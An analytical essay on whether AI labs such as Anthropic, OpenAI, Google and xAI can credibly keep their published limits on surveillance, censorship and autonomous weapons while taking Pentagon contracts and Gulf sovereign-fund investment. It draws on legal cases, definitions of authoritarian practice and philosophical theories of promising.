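# Whether AI labs can credibly promise to restrain authoritarian uses of their systems while accepting state and investor money

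## What the labs have promised and whose money they take

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The leading American ones are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Google, and xAI, now a division of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. All four publish statements about how people may use their systems, and several of those statements rule out mass surveillance, censorship or weapons that kill without a human decision. All four have also won contracts from the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War). Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have taken money from sovereign wealth funds, which are investment funds owned by states, or from companies that such funds back, and some of these states are authoritarian.

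Two documents that Anthropic published in May 2026 show the difficulty. The summary of Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China published on 14 May, begins: "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment." Two weeks later Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $65 billion at a $965 billion valuation, and it listed MGX among the significant investors. MGX is an AI investment company from Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates. According to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026), the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala and the AI conglomerate G42 launched MGX in 2024, and its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser.

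The best-known criticism of Anthropic for warning about authoritarian AI while taking Emirati money is The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*. Anthropic declined to comment. The Emirates outlaw political parties and a free press, and Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political liberty, gives the country 18 points out of 100. The investment does not strictly contradict Anthropic's paper, which is about which countries build and control the best AI, because a minority shareholder in an American company does neither. The Intercept thinks the stake is probably small and the influence limited. Still, Anthropic has sold part of itself to an authoritarian state while warning of authoritarian power over AI, and it is fair to ask how credible its warnings are.

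### Anthropic's argument about democracies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called AI-powered authoritarianism "too terrible to contemplate" in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. In the same passage, which The Intercept quotes, he concluded that democracies must be able to set the terms on which powerful AI arrives, both to avoid being overpowered by authoritarian states and to prevent human rights abuses inside those states. His concern about abuses applies to a small Gulf monarchy as much as to China.

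In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic argues that authoritarian rulers have always been limited by their need for people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI may remove that need. It points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications, and expects frontier models to make such systems cheaper and more pervasive. It adds that the political system in which the best AI is built will shape the rules for its use everywhere else.

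The company argues that compute, the advanced chips on which companies train and run their models, determines who leads. American and allied firms make the best chips, and US export controls keep most of them out of China. Chinese labs stay close, the company argues, by smuggling chips, renting them in data centres abroad, and using "distillation", which means collecting American models' answers in bulk to imitate those models. If governments closed those routes, it says, the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The paper then describes 2028 with that lead and without it. In the scenario without it, the best models enable automated repression at scale.

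In it, Anthropic asks governments to tighten export controls, punish distillation and promote American AI abroad, but promises nothing about its own customers or shareholders. Yet it expresses a general concern about "any powerful authoritarian political systems with access to frontier AI systems", and critics have taken that wording literally. Anthropic's standing policy page, *Policy*, has a similar mix. Most of it is advice to governments, based on the reasoning that elected governments answer to their people and so face checks on how they use technology. But it also contains the company's own rule that nobody may use Claude for censorship or disinformation.

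### Usage policies and red lines

Labs usually put such rules in a usage policy, the terms they set for customers and can normally amend on their own. Anthropic has amended its policy several times. The June 2024 version barred customers from using Claude to identify content for a government to censor (Anthropic, 2024). The version announced for September 2025 restricted surveillance, tracking, profiling and biometric monitoring (Anthropic, 2025). In April 2026, ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms and summarises them by machine, recorded a clause against designing "weaponization and delivery processes for the deployment of weapons" (*Anthropic Usage Policy*, 2026). The current text took effect on 12 November 2026. ConductAtlas lists among its provisions an explicit ban on weapons development and a clarification that the policy excludes no industry as such. An arms manufacturer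 can therefore be a customer if it does not use Claude for prohibited work.

Anthropic's September 2025 policy let the company tailor its restrictions for government customers, according to an earlier ConductAtlas summary. A government agency may therefore be using Claude under a contract that outsiders usually cannot read, rather than under the published policy.

A red line is meant to be firmer than a usage policy: it is a use that a lab says it will not permit, whatever the customer offers or threatens. In February 2026, during a dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic named mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons as red lines. It argued that surveillance law has not kept up with AI. The US government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of any person's life. Anthropic was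 therefore refusing a use that it believed might well be legal. It was more accommodating on weapons, and described partially autonomous ones, such as those Ukraine uses, as vital to defence.

OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon that same month to deploy its models on classified networks, and announced three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as a "social credit" system that scores citizens. Later in 2026 it issued principles for national security and law enforcement work, in which it promises to support uses that strengthen democratic governance and avoid concentrating power. OpenAI describes the principles as an evolution in its approach, so they may change again. An accompanying post applies them to current and future partnerships and restates the three contractual restrictions. For ordinary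 customers, OpenAI's Usage Policies forbid "national security or intelligence purposes without our review and approval", so the company decides case by case.

The word "domestic" appears in both companies' red lines on surveillance. Neither line, as worded, covers an American agency watching people abroad.

Google and xAI have promised less. Google's AI Principles, as revised in February 2025, call for human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but do not prohibit any specific use. An earlier version had excluded weapons and certain kinds of surveillance. xAI's January 2025 Acceptable Use Policy prohibits critical harm to human life, weapons of mass destruction and violations of a person's privacy, but does not single out governments.

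### What the Pentagon buys

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each a two-year contract worth up to $200 million. Bowden (2025) reports in *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* that the companies were to build prototypes for national security work, including "agentic" systems that carry out a series of steps by themselves, and that the office would make many of the latest models available to combatant commands and the Joint Staff for general use. Anthropic was to develop prototypes on the department's own data. Google supplied specialised chips for training models and software that lets AI agents search an organisation's files.

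These sums are modest for the companies. According to Semafor, Anthropic spends at least $1.25 billion a month on compute, so the award, if the Pentagon paid it in full, would cover about five days. The military AI business as a whole is much larger. *The rise of the military-technology complex*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, counts more than $5.8 billion that the Pentagon earmarked in the last fiscal year for nine AI firms, including older contractors and large technology companies. Even that is a small fraction of the Pentagon's budget of nearly $1 trillion.

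The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic after the dispute over the company's red lines, and a federal appeals court upheld its exclusion from military contracts in September 2026 (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). A month earlier, a judge in California had ruled that a separate designation of the company as a supply-chain risk was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026).

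### Why the labs need so much capital

Frontier labs pay for computing power to train a model and again every time a customer uses it. They also have to commit years ahead, because data centres and power supplies take a long time to build. Anthropic's announcement of the May 2026 round listed agreements for up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon, where a gigawatt is roughly the output of a nuclear reactor, and another five from Google and the chip designer Broadcom. It also listed access to the data centres of SpaceX, the parent of Anthropic's competitor xAI.

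In October the company filed a prospectus before selling shares to the public. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the filing lists $417 billion of future leases for compute and infrastructure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, puts total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, presumably because he counts more than leases. Revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion. At that rate the $800 billion equals about twelve years of sales, though sales had grown by 45 per cent in three months, and the payments fall due over many years.

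It is not entirely clear whether the labs are losing money. Associated Press' *Anthropic surges in market debut after biggest IPO on record* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division have all lost more than they have made. But Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's reported $80 billion loss to an accounting rule that required it to revalue notes it owed to investors as its share price rose. Its cash flow was positive in the first half of 2026, and it still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. On those figures, Anthropic wants capital less to cover current losses than to back its enormous commitments to suppliers, which it would still owe if growth stalled. One investor told Semafor that the company was balancing delicately between growing too fast and going bankrupt.

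State funds are among the few investors that can write cheques as large as the labs need. MGX co-led Anthropic's $30 billion round of February 2026 and OpenAI's $122 billion round, and joined a $20 billion round at xAI (Varghese, 2026, *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*). The Qatar Investment Authority has invested in Anthropic and xAI, and HUMAIN, an AI company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, has invested in xAI. State money also comes from outside the Gulf. Singapore's two state investors, GIC and Temasek, joined Anthropic's May round, which GIC co-led. Anthropic had at first ruled out Gulf money on moral and national security grounds.

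The stock market has since become another source of money. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) puts its value at the opening price above $2 trillion. According to Varghese, MGX bought more shares in the offering and had a paper gain of about $20 billion by the close of the first day's trading, roughly 1 per cent of the company's value at the time.

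The table sets each company's promises beside its contracts and its state-linked money, with the date of each entry.

| Company | Stated principle | Document | Main defence contracts | State-linked investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons (Feb 2026); no weapons development (Nov 2026); no censorship (policy page, 2026) | Statement on the Department of War; Usage Policy; policy page | Award of up to $200m (July 2025); court upheld exclusion from military contracts (Sept 2026) | MGX (Feb, May and Nov 2026); GIC and Temasek (May 2026); Qatar Investment Authority (by June 2026) |
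| OpenAI | No mass domestic surveillance, directing of autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions (Feb 2026, restated later that year) | Pentagon agreement; post on its national security principles | Award of up to $200m (July 2025); classified deployment (Feb 2026) | MGX (by June 2026) |
| Google | Human oversight and respect for international law and human rights; no named ban on weapons or surveillance (Feb 2025) | AI Principles | Award of up to $200m (July 2025) | Parent company Alphabet trades publicly; MGX has backed Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design firm that grew out of Google DeepMind (Nov 2026) |
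| xAI | No critical harm to human life, weapons of mass destruction or violations of privacy (Jan 2025) | Acceptable Use Policy | Award of up to $200m (July 2025) | MGX, Qatar Investment Authority and HUMAIN (by June 2026) |

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance profit against a stated public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* quotes the purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". The wording does not mention surveillance, repression or authoritarian governments.

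### Three questions about one promise

One entry in the table is Anthropic's refusal to let anyone use Claude for mass domestic surveillance. People who argue about such promises are often arguing about different things.

One question is whether the promise binds the company, morally or legally. A borrower is bound to repay a loan even when everybody expects a default. Similarly, Anthropic might owe the public the refusal it promised, or owe it to the staff and customers who came because of that promise, and still break its word. If the statement only described current policy, Anthropic might owe nobody anything.

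A promise is credible if it is reasonable to rely on it because the company will probably have both the motive and the means to keep it. Money affects credibility through dependence, meaning the loss a company would suffer if a customer, an investor or a government withdrew its support or turned against it. A lab could be quite credible without being bound by its promise, for instance if helping with surveillance would drive away its best engineers. Even a sincere lab would not be credible if it had no way of seeing what a customer does with its model on a classified network.

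Even if a lab can credibly promise to refuse some lawful uses of its model, people can disagree about whether it should keep that promise when an elected government demands otherwise. Government customers have asked for an "any lawful use" clause, a contract term that lets them use a model for everything the law permits. One could doubt that a private company ought to overrule officials whom voters can remove, or think that its refusal is most valuable in this situation.

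## Which uses of AI count as authoritarian

Anthropic warned about authoritarian governments in its policy paper of May 2026, but its red lines of February restrict the American government, so it seems to have more than one idea of what it opposes. One possible definition of authoritarian use covers anything an authoritarian government does with AI. Another covers surveillance, censorship or coercion of political opponents, whoever carries it out. A third covers only what the governing law forbids.

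### Definitions by user, by act and by law

Political scientists usually call a regime authoritarian if it does not hold periodic free and fair elections. A lab can apply that test to its customers without knowing how any of them uses its model. Anthropic has a rule of roughly this kind. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) says the company gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

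But experts disagree about which regimes are authoritarian. Glasius's *What authoritarianism is ... and is not* (2018) compares two datasets that classify Venezuela under Hugo Chávez differently, one as a democracy and the other as a personal dictatorship from 2006. Defining authoritarian uses by who the user is also excuses elected governments. Between 2002 and 2008 the CIA secretly detained and interrogated people abroad, and the US administration hid the programme even from members of the congressional intelligence committees. Glasius thinks it would be peculiar to call the Bush administration an authoritarian regime for that, but doubts that winning an election should settle whether a government is authoritarian.

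Glasius, a professor of international relations in Amsterdam, therefore prefers to classify practices. *Taking off the blinkers* (Glasius, 2018) defines an authoritarian practice as an organised pattern of behaviour that sabotages a political actor's accountability to the people it controls, by keeping information from them or disabling their voice. Hungary's 2010 media law qualifies because it let a party-controlled board threaten broadcasters with ruinous fines, which discouraged criticism without formal censorship. A single political lie would not qualify, since the behaviour must form a pattern. Glasius and Michaelsen (2018), in *Illiberal and Authoritarian Practices in the Digital Sphere*, distinguish these practices from illiberal ones, which violate a person's autonomy and dignity. They illustrate both with the secret mass data-gathering of the US National Security Agency (NSA). Any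 definition based on practices has the weakness that a lab must know what the customer is doing, and often why, to apply it.

Defining authoritarian use by law spares the lab that judgement and is close to the Pentagon's position. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief technology officer said no further restriction was necessary because law and policy already bar mass surveillance of Americans. In May 2026 the department announced deals with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, for "lawful operational use" on classified networks.

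Defining authoritarian uses as unlawful ones works badly where rulers write the law to suit themselves. The Emirates outlaw political parties, so police there who used a model to find members of a secret party would be enforcing the law. In a democracy, officials can stretch the law. After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush's lawyers claimed that he had inherent power to authorise warrantless mass collection of phone and internet records, according to *All Lawful Use*, a guest post on Astral Codex Ten by anonymous readers of the blog. The definition is also too broad, because it covers a clerk who uses a chatbot to break a record-keeping rule, even though the clerk represses nobody.

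The three definitions give different answers in four hard cases.

| Case | Authoritarian by user? | By act? | By law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A democracy buys location and browsing records without a warrant and joins them with AI | No | Yes, if it targets opponents or escapes oversight | No, on the US government's reading |
| It does the same to foreigners abroad | No | Unclear | No, under US law |
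| A ministry in an authoritarian state uses a chatbot for routine administration | Yes | No | No |
| A democracy deploys an autonomous weapon | No | Only against its own people or its critics | No, if Pentagon policy allows the weapon |

### How purchased records become a profile

The case of the purchased records comes from the real dispute between the government and Anthropic. The government wanted Anthropic to allow analysis of bulk commercial data on Americans, such as their locations and web browsing, according to a New York Times story cited in *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, by the American privacy organisation EPIC.

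A hypothetical nurse in Ohio has apps on her phone that send its location to data brokers, companies that collect and resell personal information. The records identify the phone by an advertising code instead of her name. A stranger could learn almost nothing from a single record that places a phone at a bus stop at 8:10 on a Tuesday. But then an agency buys the records of every phone in her city, sorts them by code, and sees where each phone spends nights and working hours. Very few phones share both places, so the agency can probably identify her with an address list and a staff directory. It can also see from the same records that her phone has been to a mosque, a fertility clinic and, one Saturday, a demonstration outside an immigration office.

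The agency adds browsing records from another broker, and now knows what she reads and worries about. Older software could also join datasets, but it generally needed a shared identifier, such as a phone number. A language model can also match people by what they write and how they write it. Just Security cites studies in which AI agents matched pseudonymous accounts to public LinkedIn profiles and identified some participants in interviews that researchers had redacted. The nurse's anonymous posts about her hospital could therefore end up in her file, along with the model's guess at her politics, which may be wrong.

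An analyst can also ask which people in the city are likely to organise a protest. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical model that reads every message in a large database and gives each citizen a "presumed loyalty" score. The labour required used to prevent this. During the Vietnam war, the US Army needed about 1,500 agents to watch civil rights and anti-war groups, and it kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. A model could do much of the reading and sorting, so far fewer people would be needed.

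American agencies already buy data that AI surveillance could use. Journalists found in 2020 that US Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads, according to Just Security. The FBI told the Senate in March 2026 that it still buys location data (Techdirt, *FBI Tells Senate It’s Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data*, 2026). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies, acknowledged in a public statement that data which people often regard as not especially sensitive can "in the aggregate raise significant privacy and civil liberty concerns" (ODNI, 2024).

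### Why US law may allow it

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, but courts have traditionally held that it does not protect information people give to a business, such as a bank. The Supreme Court has made an exception for phone location records. In *Carpenter* (2018), it held that the government needs a warrant to compel a phone company to hand over seven days of location history. In *Chatrie* (June 2026), a case in which police had obtained Google's records of phones near a robbery, it extended the protection to short periods. In both cases the government had compelled a company to produce records. Agencies argue that buying data compels nobody and so needs no warrant, and *Chatrie* "tells us nothing" about purchases, according to Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment*.

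*Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* (Laperruque and Ringrose, 2026) argues that the Court's reasoning should cover government purchases of personal data. The majority held that people do not freely share private information just by using a phone in ordinary ways, and it is hard to see why paying for the data should change that. Laperruque has compared the practice to police without a warrant paying a landlord a hundred dollars for a spare key (Resch, in *Surveillance for Sale*). On this reading many current purchases would be unlawful, but the Court has not said so, and agencies keep their purchases secret, which makes them hard to challenge. Challenges can also be slow, and *Chatrie* took about seven years from the search to reach the Court.

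Congress could settle the question sooner. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop federal agencies from buying certain data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, but the Senate did not take it up. The intelligence agencies' own framework, from the same year, gives extra protection to "sensitive" data. Just Security criticizes it for letting each agency decide whether a dataset holds a "substantial" volume of Americans' personal information, and for not listing even location data as sensitive.

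So the nurse's file is probably not authoritarian under the definition by law, and certainly not under the definition by user. The definition by act is harder to apply, because an agency could use the same file to look for a foreign spy or to intimidate a protester. A lab that waits for proof of a political purpose will usually learn of the abuse too late, if at all. Glasius's emphasis on accountability helps somewhat, since nobody can hold an agency to account for files that nobody knows about. In a report that ODNI released in partly declassified form in June 2023, a panel advising the intelligence director found that the agencies did not know how much commercial data they were collecting or what they were doing with it (EPIC, *ODNI Releases Partially Declassified Report on Data Purchases*, 2023). That looks more like carelessness than sabotage of accountability, and in September 2026 ODNI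 published its first report on the purchases, with some statistics (Sherman, *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, 2026).

### Foreigners, ministries and weapons

Suppose the nurse lives in Nassau instead. The NSA once recorded virtually every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and stored each for 30 days, according to Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*. Executive Order 12333 permits such bulk collection overseas without a specific target, and no judge supervises it. Irion (2026), in *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?*, concludes that the rest of the world becomes a legitimate target of AI-enabled mass surveillance.

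NSA surveillance invades a Bahamian's privacy as much as an American's, but whether surveilling Bahamians is authoritarian is less clear. The United States does not govern the Bahamas, and listening to Bahamians does not obviously protect any ruler from challenge. In Glasius's terms, the surveillance looks illiberal, and it would become authoritarian if, say, the NSA passed the results to a government that jails its critics. Foreign and domestic surveillance also overlap, because programmes aimed at foreigners pick up Americans' messages. According to Just Security, the FBI has searched such material for people arrested at protests and for political donors.

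A transport ministry in an authoritarian state that uses a chatbot to draft bus timetables is not using it to surveil or silence anyone. This use counts as authoritarian only if the definition depends on who the user is, and a ban would mostly hurt passengers. A ban still has some justification, because a lab can find out who its customer is more easily than what the customer is doing, and the ministry might share its account with the police. But a lab that applied such a ban consistently would also have to refuse every public body in the United Arab Emirates.

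Autonomous weapons fit the definitions least well. Some missile defences on warships already work without a human decision, and a guest post on Astral Codex Ten calls these clearly appropriate, though it is wary of autonomous weapons in general. The post says its writers know of no statute that specifically regulates such weapons. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate", and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive.

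An interceptor that shoots down missiles coerces no political opponent, so it isn't authoritarian under the definition by act either. Astral Codex Ten nevertheless connects autonomous weapons with authoritarian rule. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on protesters or join a coup, and the fear of refusal restrains rulers tempted to give such orders. A robotic force that always obeys would remove that restraint, even if the government had built it for a foreign war.

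Of the three definitions, the one based on acts works best, as long as it includes effects on power. Under it, a use of AI is authoritarian if it involves watching, silencing, punishing or coercing people in ways that leave them less free and shield rulers from challenge. The loyalty score meets this definition, but the bus timetable does not. The definition leaves open how to classify a database or weapon that a government could turn against its critics but so far has not, and these are what labs are asking the Pentagon to forgo.

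### What the published red lines cover

Anthropic's two exclusions and OpenAI's three red lines mostly specify prohibited acts. On surveillance, Anthropic goes further than a definition based on law would, since it refuses a use that it believes may be legal. But Amodei supports lawful foreign intelligence work in the same passage. Anthropic reportedly agreed to let the NSA use Claude on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, but balked at its use on commercial bulk data about Americans (The Spokesman-Review). This position gives some protection to Americans, such as the nurse in Ohio, but none to foreigners abroad, such as the nurse in Nassau.

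OpenAI's limit on surveillance uses the same phrase, "mass domestic surveillance". After criticism, the company and the Pentagon added contract language on 2 March 2026 that drops "mass" and explicitly covers commercially acquired data, but forbids only "deliberate" tracking and "intentional" use. OpenAI also describes the protection as applying to "U.S. persons and nationals". In American surveillance law, a US person is roughly a citizen or permanent resident, so the protection may not cover a foreign student who organises a protest in Ohio.

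OpenAI's staff and outside lawyers have disagreed about what the red line adds to the law. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* reports that Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, said the Pentagon "has no legal authority" to analyse bulk purchased data on Americans. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, says current law does not prohibit it (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*). The red line merely repeats the law if Mulligan is right, but the line and its exact wording matter a good deal if Jain is.

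"Mass" is the most ambiguous word in "mass domestic surveillance". It could describe the amount of data an agency holds, the number of people it profiles or the way it searches. According to Astral Codex Ten, the government does not call it mass surveillance when an agency holds millions of Americans' records and searches them for one person at a time. Files on three hundred protest organisers would not be "mass" surveillance in any ordinary sense either, though they might be more useful to an aspiring autocrat than a poorly kept database of everybody. "Domestic" could refer to where people are, their citizenship or where the agency collected their data.

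Anthropic excludes only "fully" autonomous weapons, meaning those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both selecting and engaging targets. By that definition, an officer who approves forty machine-chosen targets in a minute is still in the loop. OpenAI's rule that its technology may not "direct autonomous weapons systems" sounds stricter because it omits "fully". But the contract applies the rule only where law or Pentagon policy already requires human control, which again leaves the definition to the law.

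Anthropic objects to autonomous weapons largely because they are not yet reliable. Amodei writes that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's frontier systems are not reliable enough to power them, and he offered to work with the Pentagon on improving them. He also worries that without proper oversight these weapons cannot be trusted to exercise the judgement of professional troops, and says the guardrails they need "don't exist today". If the systems improve and somebody builds the guardrails, Anthropic could drop the exclusion without contradicting anything it has said. The argument about soldiers who refuse orders would still apply, and would arguably be stronger, because a reliable robotic army is more useful to a strongman than an unreliable one.

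OpenAI's remaining line is against "high-stakes automated decisions", with "social credit" as its example. Social credit is one of the clearest cases of authoritarian use. But the category would also cover software that wrongly denies a veteran's pension, a serious but different kind of harm, and it might not cover a social credit system in which an official approves every score.

### Vague promises and narrow ones

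A promise only to oppose authoritarian uses of AI is hard to break, because whatever the lab sells, it can argue that the customer is a democracy, that the analysis was lawful or that the surveillance was not "mass". A lab that intends to help with surveillance can therefore make the promise as easily as one that does not, and a record of never clearly breaking it is weak evidence of restraint.

Keeping a vague promise is weak evidence that a lab is sincere. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a sincere lab never breaks its word and that an outsider initially puts the probability that a lab is sincere at 50 per cent. If the promise is so vague that an insincere lab would have only a 5 per cent chance of being caught in a clear breach within a year, a year without a detected breach raises the probability of sincerity to about 51 per cent. If the promise is specific enough to make the chance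 of being caught 60 per cent, a year without a detected breach raises it to about 71 per cent.

Defenders of the red lines can reply that the lines are deliberately narrow so that a company can keep them and others can check that it does. Amodei describes his exclusions as "a narrow set of cases" and says that, to Anthropic's knowledge, they had not slowed the armed forces' use of Claude. The dispute over commercial data supports this reply. The Pentagon reportedly asked to use certain records in a specific way and Anthropic refused, so both sides evidently understood what the promise ruled out. Engineers could also plausibly train a filter to spot requests that join location records to browsing histories, but it is hard to imagine a filter that detects authoritarianism.

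OpenAI says it can "independently verify" that nobody crosses its lines, because it provides the model only through the cloud and controls the software that screens requests. But The Intercept (2026) complains that the public has no proof of this. The lab and its customer may well be able to check a narrow promise, but everyone else has to take their word for it. Such a promise is also easier to get around. For example, an agency barred from analysing purchased records can instead analyse messages it intercepted abroad, many of which are Americans' own.

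## Whether a published principle is a promise

In June 2018 Google published a list of "AI applications we will not pursue", which included weapons and some kinds of surveillance, and in February 2025 it removed the list. EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) called this breaking a promise, while Google called it an update. If the list was a promise, Google arguably needed somebody's consent to withdraw it, but if it only described Google's plans, the company could change them as long as it told the people who had relied on them.

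### Promises, intentions and predictions

Owens (2006), in *A simple theory of promising*, uses an anti-war march to distinguish predictions, declared intentions and promises. An organiser who has hired a coach wants to know whether to keep a seat for a friend. If the friend is undecided but says he will probably come, he is making a prediction, and he owes her honesty, reasonable grounds, and a warning if he later decides to stay at home. If he decides to go and tells her so, he has declared an intention, which by itself carries the same duties. Only a promise obliges him to march even if he concludes from Saturday's newspapers that the war is just. He can also tell her that he has decided to go and she should plan on it, but that he isn't promising.

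A lab can make a prediction ("we do not expect to sell to police forces") or state an intention ("we have decided not to"). Neither statement obliges it to turn down a police contract next year, though before accepting one it should warn anyone who planned around what it said. Google wrote "we will not", which can express either an intention or a promise.

Companies also make other kinds of statement. An internal policy instructs a company's staff, and the company can withdraw it at will. A contract is enforceable in court, but usually only by its parties. An advertisement is meant to attract customers, and the law mostly requires that it not mislead them. One document can serve several of these purposes. A lab's usage policy sets contract terms for its customers and rules for its staff about which accounts to close, and it may reassure newspaper readers who will never use the product.

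### Why promises bind

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon thinks promises bind because people have an interest in being able to rely on what others tell them they will do. His Principle F applies when one person deliberately leads another to expect some act, knowing the other wants assurance and intending to give it, and both know all this. The first person must then do it unless the second consents to a change or some special justification arises. Under Scanlon's weaker principles for other expectations, a warning can be enough, but Principle F requires the act itself, according to the course notes for Pomona College's *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche* (2023).

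On Scanlon's account, people can make promises without a custom of promising. Liberman (2020) recounts Scanlon's example of two strangers from different societies who stand on opposite banks of a river, each with the other's hunting weapon on their side. They promise each other an exchange, although they share no conventions. The account is useful for judging AI companies because no settled custom determines what a page of "AI principles" commits a company to.

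Owens doubts that reliance explains the obligation to keep a promise. Suppose a man's doctor tells him he will be ill in bed tomorrow, and he tells an acquaintance who wants to avoid him at a party. She can rely on the forecast at least as much as on a statement of his intentions. Yet if he recovers, he may go to the party, perhaps after warning her. If he had promised not to go, he would have to stay away. Owens concludes that a promise gives the other person the authority to decide what the promiser does, and that people want this authority for its own sake.

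The legal philosopher Joseph Raz also held that people can create obligations simply by undertaking them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this approach a normative power theory. For Raz, a promise creates both a reason to do the promised act and a reason to disregard at least some of the considerations against it.

A lab might publish "we will not build weapons" to calm its critics without wanting to give anyone else a say over its contracts. On Scanlon's account it may well have promised, because it meant people to feel assured, but on Owens's it has not, because nobody can promise without intending to take on an obligation. The legal scholar Patrick Atiyah thought that behaving in a way others would reasonably take as binding oneself was enough. Owens replies with the case of a man who goes through a wedding with the wrong woman because he believes it is a rehearsal, and who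 surely isn't bound to her. The example is convincing for the man, but Atiyah's standard seems fairer for a large company, because its lawyers can read a statement before it goes out.

### Whether a company can promise

Both accounts are about individuals, but Peter French argued in 1979 that a corporation can also intend and undertake things. He reasoned that its internal decision structure, roughly an organisation chart and a set of rules, turns the acts of particular people into corporate decisions. In their 2011 book on group agency, Christian List and Philip Pettit add that a group can hold a view that most of its members reject.

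Suppose three directors must decide whether to sell a model to a police force. Two think the police would use it for mass surveillance, and two think the company should refuse all such uses, but only one director believes both things. If the board votes directly on the sale, it approves by two to one. If it instead votes on each question separately and follows the results, it refuses, although most directors favour selling. A company that decides in the second way has a position of its own, which can outlast the directors who voted. It therefore makes sense to ask in 2025 whether Google is keeping a promise it made in 2018, whoever now sits on the board.

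### The argument from reliance

The case for treating a published principle as binding has four premises:

1. The lab published the principle to win people's trust.
2. Staff, customers or officials relied on it.
3. Knowingly inviting people to rely on one's word creates an obligation to keep it.
4. Nothing has since cancelled or excused that obligation.

Google's 2018 principles fit the claim about trust well. Google had developed AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon under Project Maven. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that thousands of employees signed a petition against the work and dozens resigned. Google published the principles days after confirming that it would not renew the contract, and described them as "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". Google could have instructed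 its engineers in a private memo, so its decision to publish the principles suggests that they were meant as more than internal policy.

Reliance is harder to prove, but there is some evidence of it. TIME reported that in May 2024 nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5 per cent of the AI division's staff, signed a letter asking its leaders to uphold the principles and cut off military users. Lila Ibrahim, the division's chief operating officer, responded at a staff meeting that June that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weaponry or mass surveillance, according to notes of the meeting. She added that she had joined Google and stayed because of its record on safe and responsible AI. Some of her staff probably did so for the same reason.

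A sceptic can reply that a statement to the whole world has no identifiable promisee, someone who can insist on the promise or release the company from it. English law dealt with a similar problem in the 1890s. The Carbolic Smoke Ball Company had advertised £100 to anybody who used its inhaler as directed and still caught influenza, and said it had deposited £1,000 with a bank to show it was serious. Louisa Carlill became a promisee by using the inhaler as the advertisement asked, and when she caught influenza and sued, the Court of Appeal made the company pay.

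Employees who took or kept a job because of a principle are in a position somewhat like Carlill's. DeepMind's founders, who sold their company to Google in 2014, have a better claim. Turner reports in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, says the sale agreement ruled out any military or intelligence use of its technology. On either account, that looks like a promise to identifiable people. But people can release a company from a promise it made to them, and Hassabis co-wrote the 2025 post that announced Google's new principles.

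The person with the most to lose if a lab breaks a published principle may be unable to claim that it broke a promise to her. An agency might use a lab's system to turn purchased records about a nurse in Ohio into a profile of her. A promise not to help with surveillance protects her, but the lab did not make it to her, and she has probably never read it. She could complain that the agency spied on her, and perhaps that the lab helped, but it would be harder to argue that the lab broke its word to her.

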